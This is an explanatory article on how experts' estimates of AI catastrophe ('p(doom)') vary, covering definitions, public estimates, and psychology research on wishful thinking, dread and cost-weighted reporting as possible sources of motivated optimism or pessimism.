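# Motivated optimism and pessimism in expert judgments of AI catastrophe

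## What is being estimated, and what it means for a belief to be motivated

Researchers, forecasters and executives who have seen much the same evidence about artificial intelligence (AI) give very different probabilities that it will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such a probability is commonly called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term began around 2009 as an in-joke on internet forums devoted to rationality and became common in 2023, when prominent scientists started to warn about AI in public. Published values range from 0% to more than 99%.

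Motive may explain part of that spread. A belief is motivated when it depends partly on what a person wants, fears or gains by holding it, and not only on the evidence. Critics accuse optimists, who give a low probability of catastrophe, of wishful thinking or of protecting an industry, and pessimists, who give a high one, of dread or of devotion to a cause. Calling someone an optimist or a pessimist does not imply that they are wrong, since a person with a motive for a belief may still be right.

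### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of it within a decade above 10%. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. The BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) noted that Hubinger did not explain how such systems would kill everyone.

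Much of the criticism concerned the percentage. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that when such a person says "10%", the public takes it for an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He recalled that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made vague pundits accountable by tying their forecasts to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. This method works poorly for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check a correct one.

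Some people who give numbers concede much of this. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, repeated an estimate of 10–20% in August 2026 and added that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

### What kind of number it is

A p(doom) is a credence, which is how probable a person takes a claim to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction by 2036 should bet and plan as if extinction were as likely as drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten. Credences don't have to be based on counts of past cases, only consistent with each other. For example, a person cannot consistently think extinction more likely than a wider class of disasters that includes it.

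Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects mainly to this freedom. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, and the next year's records could have proved him wrong. No record could disprove a p(doom) of 30%, because it is compatible with both catastrophe and its absence.

The complaint is partly right. Every probability strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with either outcome, including a 30% forecast for an election. But the election forecaster has made hundreds of other forecasts that anyone can check, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions. A p(doom) therefore deserves much less trust than a good election forecast. It is still meaningful, because a government deciding whether to restrict AI acts on some view of the danger, even if no official writes down a percentage. And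 if the number mainly describes a state of mind, as the Cosmos essay says, then what produced that state of mind matters a great deal.

### How the definition and the deadline change the number

People mean different things by "doom". In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it would hit roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential if humanity would never recover. Existential catastrophes in this sense include extinction and permanent collapse. Many writers add futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

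One person can hold several of these numbers at once. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, often appears in lists of extinction estimates at 10–25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his actual statement, which was about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" and included misuse by people and governments as well as failures of the AI itself. Hinton has two figures for a different reason. In 2024 his independent impression was above 50%, and the familiar 10–20% was his estimate after allowing for other people's views.

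Deadlines matter just as much. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% over four years and about 54% by the end of the century. Few experts expect a constant risk, since most pessimists tie the danger to the arrival of systems far more capable than today's, but a percentage still means little without a date. Deadlines are also easily misreported. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, then changed it to "by 2030" a few lines later.

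Some estimates are also conditional. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave an estimate of 50%, assuming someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A person who agreed with him but thought superintelligence was only 40% likely would put the risk from it at 20%.

Well-known people have given the following estimates in public. A dash means that the common lists give no particular event or deadline for the number.

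| Person | Estimate | Date | Event, deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.9% or more | undated | within 100 years |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, early writer on AI risk | above 95% | undated | – |
| Max Tegmark, physicist and AI researcher | above 90% | April 2025 | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster, formerly of OpenAI | 70–80% | April 2025 | – |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | October 2026 | if superintelligence is built |
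| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | April 2023 | future irreversibly spoiled within ten years of powerful AI |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | October 2026 | – |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | August 2026 | – |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | September 2026 | all humans dead within ten years |
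| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | below 0.01% | April 2024 | – |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | 0% | June 2024 | – |

Better definitions would narrow this spread but not remove it. Harford cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the first outcome can't be more likely than the second. Yet Hubinger's probability for the first is at least twice the AI systems' probability for the second, so clarifying terms can't reconcile the two forecasts.

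Experts disagree even when they answer the same question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that when 1,321 AI researchers answered an identically worded question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question set no deadline, and some of them may have imagined different ones, but this seems unlikely to explain such a wide range.

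### Four reasons why two experts may differ

The most innocent reason experts disagree is that they have different evidence or different priors, the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence. A lab employee who has tested an unreleased model knows things that an outside professor does not. Priors can matter even more. Suppose two researchers start at 1% and 30%, and agree that a new experiment's result is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by three. Without either making a mistake, the first arrives at about 3% and the second at about 56%.

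The Cosmos essay, following the philosopher Alan Hájek, points out that one can group extinction by AI with new technologies that went wrong or with catastrophes that struck a whole species, and that each grouping suggests a different prior. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, traces much of the dispute to different standards of evidence. Some of the speakers it covers hold that a valid probability requires past occurrences and a known mechanism, which rules out most of the pessimists' case from the start.

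Experts also make errors that have nothing to do with what they want. The best-known is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, before asking people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. The median answer was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. A machine-learning researcher who fills in a survey just after reading Hinton's 10–20% may likewise stay too close to that estimate. Something similar seems to happen in language models. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 of them and got a median of 10%, with nine in ten models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo an average of what people have written. If so, their answers are a fair illustration of how people come to repeat a number already in circulation, though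 developers' training choices may also have shaped them.

People with motivated beliefs report exactly what they believe, but they might have believed something else if they had wanted something else. For example, an engineer whose savings are in an AI company's shares may read ten arguments for danger and find a small flaw in each, and a safety researcher who gave up another career to work on AI safety may do the same with ten reassuring results.

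In strategic reporting, a person states a number that differs from their credence because of the effect they expect it to have. Harford retells the story of Louis XI's astrologer, who, when the king was about to have him killed, predicted that his own death would come three days before the king's. Many readers explained Hubinger's post in this way. Axios describes two popular readings of the post, a communications blunder and deliberate "fear marketing" ahead of a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. These can hardly both be right, and the fact that people so readily accepted either suggests that a charge of hidden motive can catch on with little evidence.

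Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, replies that researchers in this tradition have published the same fears since at least 2008, long before there was anything to sell. This is a good argument against the marketing theory, but it doesn't show that the fears are unmotivated, because people hold motivated beliefs sincerely. An expert's sincerity is evidence only against strategic reporting.

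We can write the four reasons as a sum, *r* = *w* + *u* + *m* + *s*, where *r* is the number a person reports and *w* is the credence that their evidence and priors would warrant. Unmotivated error shifts the number up or down by *u*, motive by *m* and strategy by *s*. The public sees only *r*. A p(doom) of 2% or 90% is compatible with any value of *m*, including zero, so nobody can infer a person's motives from the number alone.

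### Wanting to be accurate and wanting a conclusion

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated belief in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the right answer, whatever it is, and tends to use the methods of reasoning that seem most appropriate. A person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular answer, and tends to use the methods and memories most likely to produce it. Having a motive is therefore not a defect in itself, because wanting to be right is also a motive. It usually helps, though a careful reasoner with a bad method will still go wrong.

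Kunda also argued that directional goals have limits, because people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer and give up or soften the conclusion when they can't. An AI researcher who wants to believe the technology is safe will therefore look for respectable reasons, such as that an alarming experiment was artificial or used an old model, or that the next version will be easier to control. Each of these may be true, but the motive shows in which reasons the researcher looks for and when the researcher stops looking.

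If Kunda is right, motives can influence beliefs most when people can make a respectable case for several answers, as they unusually often can about AI catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that they diverged most on how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes, and that estimates are especially hard to calibrate for risks such as misalignment, which have no historical base rate. A weather forecaster who lets hope into a forecast can see the error the next day, whereas someone with a p(doom) of 1% or 60% may go a whole career without an event that clearly counts against it. The forecast is also personal to a degree rare in science, because it concerns the forecaster's own death and that of their children, and often the worth of their work and the reputation of their employer.

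None of this shows that motive has changed anyone's estimate. Ambiguous evidence and missing feedback leave just as much room for honest differences in priors and for anchoring. Only the personal stakes relate specifically to motive, and they can push estimates up or down.

### Who the experts are

Four groups supply most of the estimates, and none has expertise in human extinction itself. Machine-learning researchers design and study AI systems, often without working on catastrophic risk. Safety researchers study how such systems might fail or escape control. They know the arguments for catastrophic risk best, and many chose the field because those arguments already worried them. Staff at AI laboratories see new models before anyone else, and their employers profit from those models. Superforecasters are generalists with top records on short-range questions in past forecasting tournaments.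 They are practised at estimating probabilities, and their estimates of extinction risk differ from the specialists' by roughly a factor of ten.

Forecasters who are skilled at nearer-term questions have not always predicted AI progress well. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%.

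An estimate can depend as much on who is asked as on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked a version of the researchers' question, gave a median in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject. However, they also answered at least two years later, chose from bands instead of giving a number, and were asked a question with an extra word, so the difference can't all be attributed to self-selection.

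The groups also overlap. Hubinger is both a safety researcher and a laboratory employee. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed research at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, the day after Hubinger's post. Anyone comparing safety researchers with laboratory staff has to decide how to classify such people, and the choice may affect the result.

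## How hope can lower an estimate

People can suffer over a disaster long before it happens, even if it never does. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% may lie awake over it, and would probably sleep well if they put it at 1%. Lowering the estimate brings immediate relief, and if the lower estimate is wrong, they suffer the consequences later or not at all. This gives people a motive for wishful thinking, which means judging an outcome less likely because one doesn't want it, or more likely because one does.

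### Why a little optimism costs so little

Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) models optimism as a trade-off. It assumes that people get part of their present happiness from what they expect to happen, which economists call anticipatory utility. An optimist therefore enjoys the present more but gets worse results from acting on a false belief. In the model, the beliefs that make a person happiest on average over a lifetime, counting both effects, are typically rosier than the truth. This is because a person with accurate beliefs already makes the best available decisions, so a slight error barely harms them, whereas the pleasure of optimism grows in direct proportion to the error. The mind adjusts the beliefs unconsciously, and the person takes them for honest estimates.

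A simplified version, which is not Brunnermeier and Parker's own, shows how this works. Let *p* be the credence that a person's evidence warrants and *q* the credence they settle on. Let *a* measure how much dread they feel per unit of probability, and *c* how costly it is for them to stray from the evidence, either because bad decisions follow or because it is hard to fool oneself. The person settles on the *q* that minimises

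*a·q* + (*c*/2)(*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the dread and the second is the penalty for being wrong. Setting the derivative to zero gives *a* + *c*(*q* − *p*) = 0, so *q* = *p* − *a*/*c*.

Suppose the evidence warrants 10%, with *a* = 0.03 and *c* = 0.5. The person's estimate, *q*, is then 4%. Moving from 10% to 9% removes 0.0003 units of dread and adds only 0.000025 units of penalty for departing from the evidence. Moving from 4% to 3% would remove the same amount of dread but add 0.000325 units of penalty, so the person stops at 4%. Ambiguous evidence lowers *c* because a comforting reading is easier to defend. The estimate falls to 2.5% if *c* is 0.4, but is 7% if the evidence is clear and *c* is 1.

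In this version, the distortion lowers an estimate by six percentage points whatever the evidence warrants, so 50% becomes 44% and 10% becomes 4%. Dread of ordinary strength could therefore turn a moderately worried expert into an optimist, but not a convinced pessimist.

Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, describe how people reach such beliefs. Some avoid the information, like people at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a free and accurate test. Others receive the bad news but explain it away, misremember it or forget it. Bénabou and Tirole also argue that people distort a belief most easily when being wrong does them little personal harm. They give the example of voting, where one person's mistaken opinion almost never changes the result. Most estimates of AI risk are similar. If the evidence warrants 10%, a professor who says 2% will probably make the same choices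 and face the same future as one who says 10%.

However, people can be hopeful about their own prospects and still be pessimistic about the world. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, identical investors with identical information can bet for or against an asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of them believe the chance is 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against it. Each investor is hopeful about their own bet, so wishful thinking alone can make people disagree even when they have seen the same evidence.

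### Experiments with shocks and losses

Wishful thinking is hard to detect in everyday life, because people with different hopes usually have different information too. Krizan and Windschitl note in their 2007 review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, that before the 1932 US presidential election 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could a preference for backing likely winners. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to control which outcome each person hopes for.

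*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it leaned left or right. They knew in advance which direction was dangerous. If the patch leaned that way, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds, at a strength they had rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. Their answers could not affect the shock, and accurate answers earned money, so they did best by reporting what they saw.

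Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the harmless patches but only 68.6% of the threatening ones. The researchers varied which direction was dangerous, so a general tendency to see leftward tilts can't explain the gap. The later experiments were online and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

| Experiment | People | Task | Bad outcome | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
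| 1 | 60 | tilt of one striped patch | electric shock | 4 |
| 2 | 221 | tilt of one striped patch | losing £0.10 or £5 | 17 |
| 3 | 426 | overall tilt of eight patches | losing £1 | 4 |
| 4 | 407 | more red or more blue dots among 100 | losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | tilt of one striped patch | losing £0.50 | 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | tilt of one striped patch | not gaining £0.50 | −5 |

Across the first four experiments, people were right about 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. Since guessing would be right 50% of the time, the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over guessing.

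Engelmann and colleagues also tested two other explanations. One was that fear simply made people careless. If so, they should have done clearly better overall when there was nothing to lose, but they did no better in the fourth experiment and only 2.7 points better in the second. The other explanation was that people thought their answers controlled the losses. But the gap was 8.3 points among the 81% who correctly said afterwards that only the pattern mattered, and 9.7 points among the rest, which is not a significant difference.

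In all of the first four experiments, the gap was larger for patterns that were harder to read. With the electric shocks, it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. The trade-off models predict this, and it is the result most relevant to AI, where the evidence is very hard to read.

Two other predictions of the models failed. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious, but it widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. Rewards for accuracy up to 200 times larger made people concentrate harder and take longer, but in the first three experiments they neither improved people's answers nor reduced their wishful thinking.

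Larger rewards reduced wishful thinking only when they led people to get better evidence. This happened only in the fourth experiment, where people could take up to 40 seconds and count the dots. A larger reward narrowed the gap among the 38% who sometimes counted, but not among the more than half who never did. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and had little wishful thinking left to reduce.

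These results suggest that *q* = *p* − *a*/*c* gets the direction of the distortion right but the mechanism wrong. Making the outcome worse should have raised *a*, and paying for accuracy should have raised *c*, yet neither clearly changed the distortion. Engelmann and colleagues propose instead that people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit but not beyond it, and that the clarity of the evidence sets the limit. On this account, people believe the most comforting thing the evidence leaves open, rather than weighing comfort against accuracy.

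The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 each time the bad pattern appeared, while the other gained £0.50 each time the good pattern appeared. Both could expect to end with £8. The first group showed the usual wishful thinking, but the second was slightly more accurate when the pattern meant no gain. The first group was also more anxious and less excited, so Engelmann and colleagues conclude that anxiety probably causes the wishful thinking. They suspect that hedging caused the slight reversal for gains, because someone who correctly answers "no gain" at least collects the reward for accuracy. The reversal was small and insignificant among self-described risk-seekers, which supports this explanation.

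If the same holds for AI, a fear of extinction should lower people's estimates more than a longing for the diseases AI might cure.

### Probabilities and guesses

Krizan and Windschitl's review gives much less support to the idea of wishful thinking. They collected experiments in which researchers varied how much participants wanted an outcome they could not control. Most used a card game. The experimenter tells participants how many cards in a deck are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them something, then asks what they expect.

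Desire had a strong effect when experimenters asked whether the card *would* be marked. The odds that people predicted a marked card were 2.26 times as high when they wanted one, enough to raise the rate of such predictions from 50% to 69%. But desire had almost no effect when experimenters asked how *likely* a marked card was or how confident people were (an average of 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples). For less artificial events, such as contests between other people, five experiments gave a small average effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Their results ranged from strong wishful thinking to a slight effect in the opposite direction, and Krizan and Windschitl had to leave out two further experiments that found no effect, because the published reports lacked the necessary figures.

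A p(doom) is an answer to the second question, so this is a serious objection to explaining low estimates by hope, though it is weaker for AI than for cards. Someone who knows that five cards in ten are marked also knows the probability of drawing a marked one, but no one can work out the probability of an AI catastrophe that way. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain their hopes when they will soon find out whether they were right, which hardly applies to forecasts of extinction. And in Engelmann and colleagues' first experiment, participants' stated confidence showed about as much wishful thinking as their answers did. The shift was small, though. On average, they put the chance that they had seen the threatening pattern at 48.6%, when the true share was 50%.

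Engelmann and colleagues attribute the mixed results of earlier laboratory work to its focus on gains. This can't be the full explanation, because in many of the card games a marked card meant a loss.

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, propose a different explanation, which they call "biased guessing": people judge likelihoods fairly realistically, but when a prediction feels arbitrary, they guess in the direction they prefer. They tested this with trivia questions, such as whether a whale or a lion makes the louder noise, and paid people if a particular answer turned out to be true. Uncertainty about such questions comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance, as does much of the uncertainty about AI. Overall, people did not significantly favour the answer that would earn them money. They did so only on questions the researchers had chosen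 to be almost impossible.

In later studies, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, had students predict races between toy cars, where both chance and lack of knowledge make the outcome uncertain. In the first study, 53 students were randomly assigned to teams and could earn a snack if their team won often enough. They handled the cars before each race. When the two cars looked equally fast, students on the yellow team predicted a yellow win 75% of the time and students on the blue team 43% of the time. When the yellow car looked slower, the figures were 10% and 2%, and when it looked faster, 85% and 83%. Adding bumps and obstacles to the course to make the races more random did not change the bias. A second study with 72 students gave much the same results.

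Hope therefore seems to matter most when the evidence looks balanced. If the same is true for AI, wishful thinking would be a better explanation when someone finds both sides persuasive and concludes that things will probably be fine than when someone like Yann LeCun finds the case for catastrophe plainly weak. But an expert's hopes may already have influenced which arguments looked weak. The students could pick up the cars and see which had dents, but an expert has to decide whether an alarming experiment counts as evidence at all.

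### Good news and bad news

Experts revise their estimates of AI risk over years, whereas participants judged the striped patches at a glance, so even a mild tendency to take good news more seriously than bad could add up. A researcher might start at 10% and read ten studies, five of which should double the odds of catastrophe and five of which should halve them. An unbiased researcher would end at 10% again, but one who gave the alarming studies only half their proper weight (multiplying the odds by about 1.41 instead of 2) would end at about 2%.

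The neuroscientist Tali Sharot is the best-known advocate of the view that people update in this lopsided way. In 2011 Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked people to estimate their own chances of suffering various misfortunes, told them how common each one was, and asked again. When the true rate was lower than people had estimated, they changed their estimates more than when it was higher.

The same year, Harris and Hahn challenged the older evidence for unrealistic optimism, which was that most people rate their own risk as below average. Suppose a disease strikes five people in 100. If everyone knew their own fate, 95 of them would correctly say that their risk was below average. Unbiased people who know only a little about their own risk can produce a milder version of the same pattern.

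Shah and colleagues (2016) made a related objection to Sharot's method. A woman might think that the average risk of a disease is 30% and put her own at 20% because she exercises. If she then learns that the average is 25%, this is good news for her, since the disease is rarer than she thought, and she should lower her estimate. But an experimenter who compares 25% with her 20% will count it as bad news and expect her estimate to rise, so she will seem to be ignoring bad news when she is reasoning correctly. Shah and colleagues used simulations to show that unbiased reasoners could produce the lopsided pattern. In 2022, Burton and colleagues found the same pattern for events that were neither good nor bad, where people had nothing to hope for.

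Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry remained when they applied their critics' recommended analysis to both old and new data. A better defence comes from experiments in which the correct revision is known exactly. Bénabou and Tirole describe two in which people estimated how their intelligence ranked in a group, then learned whether they had scored above or below a randomly chosen member. People revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires after good news, but too little after bad news. But Engelmann and colleagues note that follow-up studies gave mixed results, and that a similar experiment with monetary prizes found no asymmetry. Judging one's own intelligence also involves self-esteem, unlike judging the chance of an AI catastrophe. Asymmetric updating is too uncertain to support any claim about why AI experts disagree.

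### From the laboratory to a shared catastrophe

The experiments found wishful thinking under several conditions that also apply to estimates of AI risk. The outcome is bad, the evidence is ambiguous, and experts can't check their answers the way participants could by counting the dots. Reading more papers makes self-deception harder only if it settles the question. Otherwise, it gives an expert more comforting arguments to choose from.

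We cannot apply the effect sizes from these experiments directly to estimates of AI catastrophe. Engelmann and colleagues warn that their effects varied greatly with the setting, and an eight-point gap in accuracy is not equivalent to an eight-point change in a probability. We also cannot assume that extinction causes a larger distortion because it is so much worse than losing £5, since larger losses did not clearly produce more wishful thinking in the experiments.

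The timing also differs. The participants were waiting for something that would happen within eight seconds, whereas a catastrophe might be decades away, and many experts may feel no day-to-day dread that optimism could relieve. But an optimist's calmness doesn't show whether their optimism is motivated, because they may have talked themselves out of a fear or never seen a reason for one.

The mechanism applies to pessimists too. They presumably feel more dread than optimists and so have more to gain from a lower estimate. In the experiments, people who reported more anxiety showed somewhat more wishful thinking, although the link was weak. If the same is true of AI, a pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% may have evidence that warrants a higher estimate.

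A question about climate change was the closest the experiments came to a remote, shared danger. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reported that people more prone to wishful thinking in the laboratory worried neither more nor less about climate change. This is slight evidence against extending the laboratory results to such dangers, but the question measured worry rather than probability estimates.

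The participants also could not prevent the harm, while some AI experts can affect the outcome. Engelmann and colleagues leave open whether being able to prevent the harm would reduce wishful thinking, but it would certainly make wishful thinking harder to identify. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, as Krizan and Windschitl point out, and is then right to expect a better result. Similarly, a safety researcher may lower an estimate because they expect the field's work to succeed, which is not wishful thinking if the expectation is sound.

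Finally, an AI catastrophe would affect everyone, whereas people in the laboratory faced their shocks alone. Bénabou and Tirole argue that sharing a danger can make denial contagious. When colleagues ignore the danger, it grows, which makes it more painful for everyone else to face and so more tempting to deny. They expect this most in groups whose members share a fate and have few ways to escape it, and where the bad outcome is rare but disastrous. For example, they cite the investigations of the Challenger and Columbia accidents, which found that NASA's managers had come to treat worsening faults in the space shuttle as normal.

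An AI company whose staff believe its product could kill everyone, including them, fits this description closely. The theory predicts that such a company will stay silent or reassure people. But Hubinger, of Anthropic, publicly put the risk above 10%, so denial has not spread to everyone there.

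## How dread can raise an estimate

Fear can also raise an estimate. An expert may treat their own alarm as evidence of danger, overstate a danger because missing it would be far worse than a false alarm, or expect the worst so that bad news will hurt less. These responses have different causes, and some of them are not motivated beliefs.

### Treating a feeling as evidence

People judge a technology's risk by more than the number of people it kills. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, described studies in which people rated hazards on many qualities. Most of these qualities fall into two groups. A hazard scores high on "dread" if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly, involuntary and dangerous to future generations. It scores high on "unknown" if it is new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, a course page based on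 Slovic's paper, uses nuclear power as an example of a dreaded hazard and genetically engineered food as an example of an unknown one. An AI catastrophe would score high on almost every quality in both groups, so we should expect people to find it unusually frightening.

But people can find something frightening without thinking it probable. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues argue in *Risk as Feelings* (2001) that vivid images and personal experience strongly affect how people feel about a risk, while its probability has little effect. People with phobias usually know that they have little to fear. Similarly, an AI researcher could be terrified of an AI catastrophe and still put its probability at 2%.

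Feelings sometimes change the probabilities people state. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by Johnson and Tversky, in which people gave higher estimates for causes of death such as floods and disease after reading sad newspaper articles than after reading happy ones. Fear may have a stronger effect than other unpleasant emotions, since Lerner and Keltner found in 2001 that frightened people were more pessimistic about the future than angry people. Anxious people also tend to interpret ambiguous events as threatening, and much of the evidence about AI is ambiguous.

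In the experiments where anxiety led people to underestimate a threat, participants feared the thing they were judging, which gave them a motive to deny it. The newspaper readers carried a mood over from a different task, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A rise in an expert's p(doom) is an unmotivated error if it comes from gloom about something else, but a motivated belief if it comes from fear of AI itself. That fear may also lead the expert to deny the danger, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger among AI experts.

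People tend to discount a feeling once they trace it to an irrelevant source. A researcher who realises that they slept badly can set their gloom aside, but dread that comes from thinking about AI looks relevant, so they may treat it as further evidence and count the arguments behind it twice. Suppose the arguments for catastrophe warrant an estimate of 10%, and reading them fills a researcher with dread. If the researcher treats the dread as new evidence, twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, they will double the odds and raise their estimate to about 18%.

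Feelings can be good evidence when experience has trained them. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a card game with four decks, two of which paid more per card but lost money overall because of occasional large penalties. After some practice, healthy players showed a stress response in their skin just before drawing from a bad deck. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not, and they went back to the bad decks sooner after a loss and often went bankrupt, even though they understood the game. The healthy players had learned their fear by losing money on those decks, but nobody has experience of extinction to learn from. Loewenstein and colleagues add that if the risky decks had paid better overall, fear would have cost the healthy players money.

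Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people tend to ignore how improbable it is. In one experiment, people wanted the same payment to face a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as a 100% chance. They knew the odds, so this shows how emotion affects what people demand, not what they believe. If the same happens with AI, a frightened person may want the same restrictions whether they think the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20%, and their policy views will be a poor guide to their p(doom).

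### Allowing for the cost of a mistake

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, argues that people lean towards overestimating a probability when underestimating it would do more harm. If a doctor mentions a slight chance of skin cancer, a patient who underestimates the risk may miss check-ups that would have saved them, while one who overestimates it only has a few unnecessary check-ups. People who thought themselves equally likely to get skin cancer and stomach trouble took "a slight chance" of skin cancer to mean a higher probability than "a slight chance" of stomach trouble.

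We can calculate how far a cautious person would lean. Let *p* be their credence in a catastrophe and *q* the number they report. Suppose they measure an error by its square, and count missing a catastrophe *k* times as heavily as a false alarm. The penalty is *k*(1 − *q*)² if the catastrophe happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

*kp*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2*kp*(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *p*)*q* = 0, so the best report is

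*q* = *kp*/(*kp* + 1 − *p*).

With a credence of 5% and *k* = 4, *q* is 0.2/1.15, or about 17%. If *k* = 1, then *q* = *p*, so someone who minds both errors equally does best to report their true credence. The formula multiplies the odds by *k*.

| Credence | Report if *k* = ¼ | Report if *k* = 4 | Report if *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 1% | 17% | 51% |
| 20% | 6% | 50% | 83% |
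| 50% | 20% | 80% | 95% |

Two experts who both believe the chance is 5% could therefore report 5% and 51%, and nobody could tell from the numbers that they agreed. Caution can also lower a reported estimate. Someone who believes the chance is 20% but thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, perhaps because needless restrictions would delay medical advances, would report 6%.

Someone who knows that their credence is 5% but says 17% to be safe is reporting strategically, while someone who has come to believe 17% without noticing the adjustment has a motivated belief. In both cases, anyone who uses the number to make a decision may count the severity of the catastrophe twice. Suppose a policy costs 10 units and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost 100. If the probability of catastrophe is 5%, the policy saves 5 units on average, which is less than it costs, but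 at 17% it appears to save 17 units and seems worth adopting. The figure of 100 already reflects how bad the catastrophe would be, so the probability should not reflect it again.

### Poisoned apples and storm warnings

*Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009) reports seven experiments on this effect, most of which Harris also published with Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn. In the first three, participants saw a picture of an orchard made up of coloured cells, too many to count quickly. They estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter, picking at random, would choose a bad apple. Some read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and others that they were sour, but everyone in an experiment saw the same pictures. People gave higher estimates for the poisonous apples in all three. The test statistics imply an average difference of about five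 percentage points in the first experiment and about three in the other two.

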